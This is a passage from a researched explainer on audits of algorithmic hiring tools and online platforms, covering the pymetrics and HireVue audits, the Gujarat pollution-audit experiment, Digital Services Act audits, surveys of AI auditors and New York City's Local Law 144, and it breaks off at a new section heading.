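The auditors wrote their report alone. They and pymetrics then agreed to produce a second account, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, for the 2021 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic meeting on AI ethics. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including the chief executive. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues state in a footnote that pymetrics contributed to the manuscript's background, design and discussion, but "did not materially author nor alter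 any audit methods or results".

The paper, which has co-authors from pymetrics, presents at least one result more favourably to the company than the report does. In the report, the auditors trained new models on data completed by the other methods. They called one of these the "fairest", although it recognised only 68% of the good performers, against 75% for the company's model. In the paper, they wrote that they could find no alternative that outperformed the company's model "in terms of fairness or predictive performance", and omitted the figures for brevity. They may have meant that no alternative was better on both counts, and there is no evidence that pymetrics asked for the change.

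In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) used the pymetrics audit paper as their main example of conflicted research. They objected that pymetrics had paid for the audit, limited its scope and supplied half the paper's authors, and that Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. They added that reviewers, who did not know the authors' names, may not have known about the funding. Young and colleagues also disclosed their own social relationship with the founder of a pymetrics competitor.

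They also doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had been unfavorable to the company. This is a fair point about the paper, which needed the company's agreement. It doesn't apply to the auditors' own report, because the contract allowed the university to publish the report regardless of its findings.

The three critics had already raised the matter in a private letter to the conference's executive committee, dated 9 December 2021 and listing nineteen authors. Young and colleagues report that the letter criticised, among other things, audits that the audited firms had sponsored and their employees had co-written. Their published paper also disputes how the audit was labelled. By a definition that Wilson and colleagues themselves cite, an external auditor has no association with the company and no privileged access to its systems. The Northeastern team had both, so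 they called their work a "cooperative audit". pymetrics nevertheless advertised its product as "independently audited".

Young and colleagues accuse the company of using the paper's acceptance in its marketing. They cite the May 2020 post for the phrase "independently audited", but that post appeared about ten months before the conference, so it is poor evidence that the company marketed the acceptance.

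The FAccT conference has since tightened its disclosure rules. According to its *Funding sources disclosure*, authors had to acknowledge direct funding in 2022 and would have to give a fuller account from 2023. The conference's *Sponsorship policy review* (2023) lists a letter of concern to the executive committee among its sources, but its recommendations cover only sponsorship of the conference, not sponsored research.

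### Faults in the audits and faults in their use

HireVue and pymetrics had bought quite different services that were both called audits. Kevin Parker, HireVue's former chief executive, complained in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that the field did not even have shared terminology.

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fairness in one use of the pre-built assessments | Whether the standard product follows the four-fifths rule |
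| Access | Interviews, meetings with staff and internal documents | Source code, files from seven jobs and full data from one |
| Payment | Terms not given in the report | $104,465, under a published contract |
| Publication | Summary report, with conditions on downloading it | Full report, with one section removed |
| Marketing | "Work as advertised" | "Independently audited" |

HireVue was responsible for presenting a finding about one use of one product as good news about its assessments in general, but the audit was also weak. ORCAA published too few figures for anyone to check its main finding. It also wrote that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard on fair hiring, although it had examined only one use. It closed by praising the company for volunteering, which it took as evidence that HireVue cares about fairness. A company with a quotable finding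 and a compliment from a well-known critic can give a misleading impression just by leaving out the caveats.

The pymetrics audit was much better. The auditors tested a precise claim, showed their work and said what they had not examined. Leaving out validity seriously limited what the result could mean, for the reasons given in the previous section, but it was not deceptive. The weaknesses were in the arrangements around the audit, especially the marketing clause and the joint paper.

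pymetrics was wrong to use the phrase "third-party" if a contract with the company rules it out, but the auditors had helped to blur the term. They called their own work an "independent audit", and hoped that it would encourage companies to take part in more "third-party" ones.

Sellers can also overstate an audit's results. Harver now sells the pymetrics assessments, and a later audit, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), was carried out to comply with a New York City law. A summary attached to it describes compliance with the audit requirements as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". An impact ratio is too narrow a measure to support that claim.

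### The case for voluntary audits

The auditors argue that problems inside these companies would otherwise stay hidden. Wilson and colleagues say companies will open their code to outsiders only if they can protect their trade secrets, which a cooperative audit lets them do. They also defend accepting payment, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and universities would be exploiting the graduate students who do much of the work. ORCAA points out that most companies never commission an audit, and that documented software is easier to examine than the private judgements of human recruiters.

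The findings give this defence some support. Someone posing as an applicant could not have discovered that pymetrics' production system accepted new models without retesting them for bias, or that Black players had more missing data. They also could not have seen how often HireVue sent candidates from different ethnic groups to a human reviewer. Critics of the pymetrics audit also relied heavily on what the auditors had disclosed.

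But a company that volunteers for an audit also chooses what to reveal. Wilson and colleagues say that their audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had already adopted and documented practices that they could check. A vendor without such practices has little reason to invite auditors, so voluntary audits will tend to miss the companies that most need them. Even pymetrics kept some of the most important evidence confidential. It showed the auditors a presentation on whether its games had been validated, but they could only encourage the company to publish the results.

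## Does it change the findings when the audited company pays the auditor?

HireVue and pymetrics each chose their own auditor, and both audits were favorable. That fits the independence argument, but the companies may instead have volunteered because they had few problems to find. Testing these explanations would require sending auditors to similar companies on different terms and comparing their reports with the facts. Economists have done this with polluting factories in India. The evidence on algorithms is weaker, and much of it comes from audits that the Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to buy.

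### How an honest report can come out soft

A company that buys an audit usually picks the auditor, agrees on what the auditor will examine and have access to, has a say in what the public reads, and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. Each of these powers can make the report milder even if no one lies.

Suppose six out of ten competent auditors would fail a borderline system and four would pass it. A company that hired one of them at random would have a 60% chance of failing the audit. But if it knew the auditors' reputations, it could hire one of the four, who would pass the system in good faith.

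Scope works in a similar way, because an auditor can accurately answer a question that the company prefers to others. The report on pymetrics, for example, could not contain unfavorable findings about combinations of groups, because the agreed scope excluded them. Limited access also matters, since an auditor who sees only policies and training records may miss faults in the software. If companies publish their good reports and keep the bad ones private, the public record will make the industry look better than it is, even if every published report is correct.

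The prospect of repeat business affects judgement calls. An auditor who is unsure whether to fail a system for a flaw or just comment on it has a reason to prefer the comment, and may not notice that preference. Psychologists have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021), in *Taming the Few*, warned of auditor capture when the Digital Services Act was still a proposal. Auditors are captured when they come to depend on the companies they examine, financially or in other ways, and this dependence biases their results.

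### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence is a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

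The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
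- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced re-checks at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors had fabricated readings that would pass without attracting attention.

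Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings at these plants within the limits, while the auditors reported about 29 percentage points more. The reforms cut this false reporting by about 80%, but the auditors at the reformed plants still reported suspiciously many readings just below the particle limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself to test whether the reformed scheme had simply attracted more honest firms. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed rules than at plants under the old ones. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with the engineers' pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

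The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

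The experiment does not show the effect of changing only the payer, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks together, and had too few plants to test each alone. They doubt that central payment would work without random assignment, because a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

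### A comparison of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Some charge the borrower for the rating, and others charge the investors who use it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues treat this as evidence of bias.

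This was not an experiment, and two agencies can disagree because they use different methods. But a difference in method would not obviously grow with the value of the client. The comparison also isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment, which introduced re-checks and bonuses along with the change in payment.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

Platforms and search engines that must be audited under the Digital Services Act must also publish the auditor's report. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* points out that the law lets platforms choose their own auditors. The first reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them. Two smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI, audited X and Wikipedia. According to Tech Policy Press, many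 of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms.

These auditors often rated their clients poorly. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. The counts of services below are calculated from its percentages.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
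| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, in the trade magazine Compact, gives a higher figure for the first round, 18 of 19, probably because it includes two services on which the auditors gave no overall opinion. By either count, most platforms failed overall but passed on most of their individual obligations.

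These results are evidence against the view that paid auditors simply approve their clients, but the failures were concentrated in some parts of the law. The most common failure in 2025, found in 43% of audit reports, was not telling people promptly what had happened to the content they reported and how to appeal. No platform failed on its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

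The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% is also hard to interpret, because platforms may have complied better or auditors may have become more lenient. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, describes the fall as a steady improvement, but it compared the reports only with one another, not with an independent check of the platforms. In Gujarat, the factories chose their own auditors, who reported 83% of readings as compliant, and only the engineers' measurements showed how many of those reports were false.

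### What the auditors did not examine

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and thought them unambitious. EY, Facebook's auditor, gave no conclusion on 14 of the company's obligations because the European Commission, which enforces the Act, was investigating the company and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding a conclusion, and argues that audits matter most for the obligations under investigation.

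EY and Meta had also agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The Act, for example, requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Meta set the threshold for Facebook at seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions too weak. He objects that an auditor who works this way checks whether a company follows its own reading of the law.

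EY said it gave no assurance about how YouTube's algorithms were designed, run or monitored, and the other large firms included similar statements. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option to see posts without personal profiling did not stay switched on. EY did not mention the problem in its report.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors had followed a general assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing, in which an examiner inspects documents, interviews staff and checks that a control works at a given moment. This approach suits a payment approval process, which should work the same way every day, but a recommender system behaves differently with each user.

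Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on TikTok, which found that the app gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that the app gave explanations would not have noticed that these were false. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run simulated accounts and record what the platform does.

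Much of this weakness comes from the standards rather than from payment. The Act leaves many of its terms undefined, and Holznagel notes that the Commission's detailed rules strictly require auditors to test algorithms only where they have "reasonable doubts". A publicly funded auditor with an accounting background might have done much the same. The agreement between EY and Meta is different, because the client and the auditor decided by contract who would interpret the vague terms.

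### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which X hired, worked under the same vague law but went further. It measured how readable X's terms of service were, published its benchmark, and gave opinions on matters the Commission was investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI was the only first-round auditor to fail a platform on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Among other things, X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

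X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. For the second round it hired the accounting firm BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed this advice. By KPMG's count, BDO gave X no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but it still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

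Albert asks whether the audit system has already been captured. The sequence is what we would expect if the independence argument were right, but it is one case, and X's reasons for the change are not public. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, while many others kept auditors that had given them negative opinions. Holznagel adds that FTI may have found more faults partly because X had more of them. FTI's report also shows that an auditor paid by a platform can still be critical.

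### Why people trust financial auditors

Companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors still rely on the results. Defenders of paid audits say that other pressures restrain these firms. Since 2002 a non-profit oversight body in the United States has decided who may audit public companies, carried out investigations and imposed fines. Auditors can also lose their licence or be sued by people who relied on a bad report. On this view, AI auditing needs similar oversight and penalties more than it needs a new source of money.

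In Gujarat, formal safeguards were not enough to make audits credible. A companion report by Duflo and colleagues, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes the rules in place before the experiment. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories still chose each new auditor, and the regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality because it did not believe them.

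Inspection can catch misconduct that other safeguards miss. Albert reports that in November 2025 the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. The regulator caught the firm, but the practice had gone on for several years. Liability can also make auditors say less. Albert thinks firms withheld opinions on platforms under investigation partly because they feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

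The other main defence of paid audits is that they give auditors access. When EY audited YouTube, it could inspect the recommender system's documents and code, which outsiders with simulated accounts cannot do. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that audits platforms without their consent, argues that auditors with no contract are less likely to be captured, but they have to work from what they can observe or persuade someone to give them. However, a company can give an auditor access without choosing the auditor itself. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give auditors all relevant data, and in Gujarat the randomly assigned auditors visited the factories, as the chosen ones did.

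### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The research on the Digital Services Act does not measure the effect of payment, because Holznagel, Albert, and Solarova and colleagues all studied auditors whom the platforms had hired and had no comparison group. The Gujarat experiment had one, but Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. Many of the auditors in their study sold reports for less than an honest audit would have cost. They also suspect that larger institutions misreport less because they have more reputation to lose. That might apply to the big accounting firms, but the comparison of credit ratings suggests that a reputation does not remove the problem.

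The Gujarat method would suit AI audits that produce a number. Where vendors choose their auditors and the audits report impact ratios, a researcher could look for a cluster of results just above 0.8, obtain the original data for a random sample of audits and recalculate the ratios. A pattern like the one in Gujarat would be strong evidence of false reporting.

Re-checking is less useful when the company has influenced the standard the auditor applies. A factory's auditor who wanted to please the client had to report a false number, because the limit was 150 milligrams whoever paid the auditor. An auditor of a social network can accept the client's own definition and truthfully report that the client meets it. Meta, for example, defines a "timely" answer to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. A second auditor could measure how often Facebook meets that deadline, but would also need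 to be free to say that 72 hours is too long.

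## What do auditors report about their own standards?

Meta could set its own deadline for a "timely" answer because the Digital Services Act does not define the word. Critics who make the standards argument think most AI auditing works this way, with each auditor and client deciding for themselves what an audit will involve. Much of the evidence comes from auditors, who have been telling researchers since 2021 that they lack shared standards.

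### One tool, two competent auditors

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and a hiring tool advances 175 of them.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 0.35 |

One auditor compares men with women. The selection rates are 0.475 and 0.40, so the impact ratio is 0.84. Comparing white with Black applicants gives the same figures, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule both times. A second auditor compares all four combinations of race and sex and calculates 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 for Black women, so the tool fails.

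Neither auditor has made a mistake or tried to please the client, and they would still disagree if a public agency paid them both. An agreed standard would specify which comparison to make. Without one, a published report would at least show which comparison the auditor chose, but a buyer with neither a standard nor a report knows only that someone audited the tool.

### The field survey of 2021

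In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) tried to map the whole field. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who audit AI systems or do closely related work, and held ten interviews with leading figures. Their anonymous survey in September and October 2021 drew 152 responses, but only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. The others included researchers, campaigners and a few regulators.

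The auditors among them gave these answers:

| Answer | Auditors |
|---|---|
| Use a standardised framework and set of tools | 7% (no denominator) |
| Linked to any documentation of their audits | 7 of 43 |
| Linked to audit results | 4 of 43 |
| Lack a commitment from the audited company to fix problems by a set time | 28 of 43 |
| Lack the power to require changes before a system goes into use | 23 of 43 |
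| Lack the ability to publish a report | 16 of 43 |
| Have recommended changes that the company did not make | 80% (no denominator) |

At most 56 people could have answered the question about frameworks, so 7% is about three or four auditors. The interviews gave a similar result. "There are literally no standards," said the head of internal auditing at a social media company.

A custom method can be a good one. Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, told the researchers that a system cannot satisfy every statistical definition of fairness at once, so someone has to make an ethical choice among them for each use. The methods of an auditor who does this carefully will not look standardised. But outsiders can tell whether the tailoring was careful only if the auditor publishes the method, so the figures on disclosure are more worrying than the 7%.

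Those figures may exaggerate the secrecy. The survey was anonymous, and some auditors may have skipped the question because linking to a report could identify them. But several said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing anything. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA, which audited HireVue, said that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require auditors to disclose at least their key results.

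Respondents also named the auditors they considered best. O'Neil came first, with nine mentions, and Raji and Buolamwini, who co-wrote the survey, were also named. Everyone with more than one mention had published at least one audit. Publishing evidently doesn't damage an auditor's reputation, but it is a weak sign of quality. For example, ORCAA's public report on HireVue contained no impact ratio for any real assessment.

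The 80% is easy to misread because it would include an auditor who had made fifty recommendations and seen only one ignored. The 28 auditors who had no commitment from companies to fix problems are better evidence that companies can commission an audit and then disregard it.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also noticed a gap between what auditors called important and what they could show. About two-thirds said they examined combinations of groups, such as Black women, but so few shared examples that the researchers could not check this claim. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to evidence that they had done so.

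### Mandatory audits, but no certificates

All 152 respondents could rank 13 possible regulations. They ranked a law requiring audits first. Formal accreditation of auditors and certification of AI systems that pass an audit were both among the three lowest-ranked options.

That ranking complicates the case for accreditation as an answer to the standards argument. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering it, because many auditors worry that their peers are not rigorous. But they accept that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, or exclude journalists and community groups who find harms but lack professional credentials.

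Compulsory audits were the respondents' first choice. About 95% wanted them for at least some systems, while 75% described the existing regulation of audits as "not or barely present". But a law that requires audits without defining them lets companies decide what counts as one. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing company Parity, expected disingenuous firms to rush in to meet the demand such a law would create. O'Neil feared instead that laws would define audits too narrowly, and New York City's law on hiring software, which took effect in 2023, does rely on the impact ratio. Among respondents, 47% wanted the law to define an audit and 53% preferred standards and guidelines.

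### How far to trust the survey

The sample is small, and 90 of the 152 respondents were in the United States, with 18 in the European Union and 16 in Britain. Comparisons between types of auditor involve very few people, since only 12 identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party.

Only 57 responses came from people the researchers had invited. The other 95 came through social media and the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that Buolamwini founded. People who follow such a group probably think worse of AI companies than the average auditor does. Their views might raise the number who call regulation inadequate, but seem less likely to reduce the number who use a standard framework.

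The answers are also self-reports from five years ago, and later writers have sometimes overstated the survey's strength. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a survey of 152 audit practitioners, but 96 of the respondents had never worked on an audit.

### What auditors said afterwards

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022, less than a year after the survey. Nearly all of the auditors' work was for private companies.

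These auditors could name many more standards, including dozens of regulations and frameworks. They were converging on two documents, the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Both were still drafts, so auditors were preparing for rules without knowing their final wording, and they told clients this. One said that when asked for his expert opinion, he had to answer that neither he nor the regulators knew.

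Many auditors had no specific measure of a successful audit, and some were surprised to be asked for one. When pressed, they mentioned lower bias scores, better-run organisations, or simply finishing the report. Almost every audit produced a technical report, but almost always for readers inside the company. One auditor said the field was changing too fast for her to reuse the previous year's metrics when she returned to a client, which makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved.

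The line between auditing and consulting was also unclear. External auditors hoped for further work from the same clients, and several auditors built models to improve accuracy or reduce bias. Many volunteered that they might not be doing "true" auditing.

Some of the blame lies with the clients. Auditors described companies that kept no list of their models and could not say where their data had come from. A standard is of little use without records to check against it, and the auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to create some. Schiff and colleagues therefore attribute the shortcomings to the profession's youth and think it is too early to call them a failure. They credit auditors with turning vague rules into usable procedures. That is a fair defence of the auditors, but it doesn't make the audits from those years more informative to outsiders.

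Written guidance was also plentiful. Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 tools for AI auditing, both documents and software, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Nearly half of the tools were for choosing or managing standards, including 75 statements of principles and similar documents, and 41 checklists or other forms of self-assessment. Only 8% of the tools for standards came with any code or data.

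The practitioners found much of this too vague to apply, and some complained that the more concrete checklists covered only fairness. One auditor from a campaign group was nervous about how readily legislators were writing audits into policy, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Regulators also often suggest disputed tools such as SHAP, a popular program that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's decision. Critics argue that people easily misuse its results.

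These studies depend on what auditors chose to tell an interviewer. Birhane and colleagues instead read what auditing firms publish. They found little about methods on the websites of three well-known consultancies, ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI. A law firm, Luminos.Law, markets much of its auditing work as "privileged and confidential". This evidence supports the survey's finding on disclosure without relying on auditors' self-reports, but it covers only a handful of firms.

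### More standards, and little evidence about practice

Auditors now have more to audit against. The AI Act became law in 2024, and Verma and colleagues note that the European Commission has ordered harmonised standards to support it, including standards for audits. NIST finished its framework in 2023. Certification has also begun. Schiff and colleagues list the CertifAIEd certificate from the engineering association IEEE, an audit scheme from the non-profit ForHumanity, and an International Association of Algorithmic Auditors.

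Whether auditors have changed what they do is much less clear. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes the AI Act and the NIST framework as the standards the field is converging on, but calls them "quite broad". A framework's instruction to manage bias would not specify which groups an auditor should compare in the hiring example.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published work on audits of how the parts of an AI system function together. It judges this work by two criteria from older audit professions, an independent auditor and systematic use of a standard, and finds both mostly missing. More than half of the documents do not specify who the auditor should be. In American aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a specific quality standard. The review concludes that these AI audits are closer to ordinary evaluations.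 Since it covers published documents, it may miss better work that firms keep private.

There is also no established way to tell a good auditor from a bad one. *Audit Cards* (2025) drew on interviews with ten experts, including people who design AI evaluations and people who write the reports. Some said the field judges evaluators mainly by reputation and by impressions of their work. The 2021 respondents had named the best auditors on much the same basis.

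The most recent survey, for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate proposed requirements for audits of robustness, meaning how well a system handles unusual or hostile inputs. It received 143 responses, or about 8%. The ratings can show which requirements specialists would welcome, but not whether any auditor follows them. None of these later studies repeats the 2021 questions, so they can't show whether the share of auditors using a standard framework has risen from 7%.

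### When a standard helps a weak audit

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines the gap between auditing standards and practice for probabilistic genotyping software, which helps forensic analysts judge whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixed sample. Drawing on earlier research, it warns that vague standards, or standards set by the company under audit, can let poor audits through and make an inadequate system more credible. This is a reason to doubt that a bad standard is better than none. Defenders of auditing assume that it is in their common reply that standards take time, as they did in accounting.

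When American federal courts decide whether to admit scientific evidence, one factor they consider is whether standards control how a technique operates. Even a weak standard could therefore help get a program's results before a jury, whereas having no standard would count against admitting them.

More standards will address the critics' objections only if the standards are specific and someone other than the audited company writes them. Disclosure can partly address those objections sooner. The pymetrics auditors devised their own tests, but readers of their report can see that the tests left out combinations of groups, and can discount the result.

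Researchers could also test directly whether a standard works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders should assess safety and security practices at leading AI companies, suggests measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. None of the surveys and interview studies measured this. A researcher could give one set of real hiring records to twenty auditors who claim to follow the same standard, and count how many pass the hiring tool.

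## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits show?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to obtain a bias audit every year and publish the results. The city specifies which groups auditors must compare, which removes one source of disagreement between them. Auditors must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Both auditors in the previous section's hiring example would therefore have had to report the ratio of 0.70 for Black women.

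### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion. It does not cover software used only to find people to invite to apply.

The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. So the law covers an employer that gives the software's score slightly more weight than an interview, but not one that uses the same software and gives the two equal weight.

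The employer or employment agency must have the tool audited. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool but does not have to. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, which makes these second-party audits. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

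Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website, with the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each group. They must also state where the data came from, how many people's sex or race was unknown, and when they began using the tool. They must give applicants ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting a different selection process, but they do not have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

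The city sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of DCWP's sample audits, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. An employer could publish these results and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

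### Who counts as an auditor?

Between July and December 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists working under the law (*Auditing Work*, 2024). Some prepared clients for an audit, some did the audit and wrote the report, some advised clients on reducing bias, and some certified that an audit had been done properly.

The interviewees disagreed about which of these services an auditor may provide. Some saw no conflict between auditing a client and advising it. Two thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict, and refused to call themselves auditors because they also gave advice. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Interviewees also said that some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. The city's rule excludes this, since it bars auditors who work for the employer.

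Auditors also struggled to get data. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but vendors often hold the records and may refuse to share them. One client had no data on applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were women because about half of Americans are. Auditors reported that people in the field guessed applicants' race or sex from their names. DCWP forbids using invented or inferred data. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the auditors denied they would do this.

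Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined. Some of the researchers had also taken a side by commenting on the city's draft rules.

### Eighteen employers out of 391

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so there were only 13 different reports.

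Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The sample also included 124 employers with no vacancy in New York City at the time. Of the 267 that had one, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The second column below shows how the city's rules apply to each.

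| Explanation | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such software | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but has decided not to post it | Yes |
| It sent its notice to applicants by post or email | No, the rules allow this for notices |
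| It posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Twenty-three of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot check this without knowing how much weight each employer's hiring managers give the software. Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so nobody can calculate what share comply.

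The published results were very favorable. Wright and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios exceeded 0.8, although their count of nine below 0.8 out of 386 would make the figure about 98%. They think it unlikely that most of the tools were fair. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

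An employer with a poor result has a reason to hide it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and may simply have stopped using the tool.

Selective publication could produce these results even if many tools were biased. Suppose 50 of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 5 of those 50 unfavorable audits and 40 of the 50 favorable ones, 89% of the published audits will be favorable.

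### A larger collection with more unfavorable results

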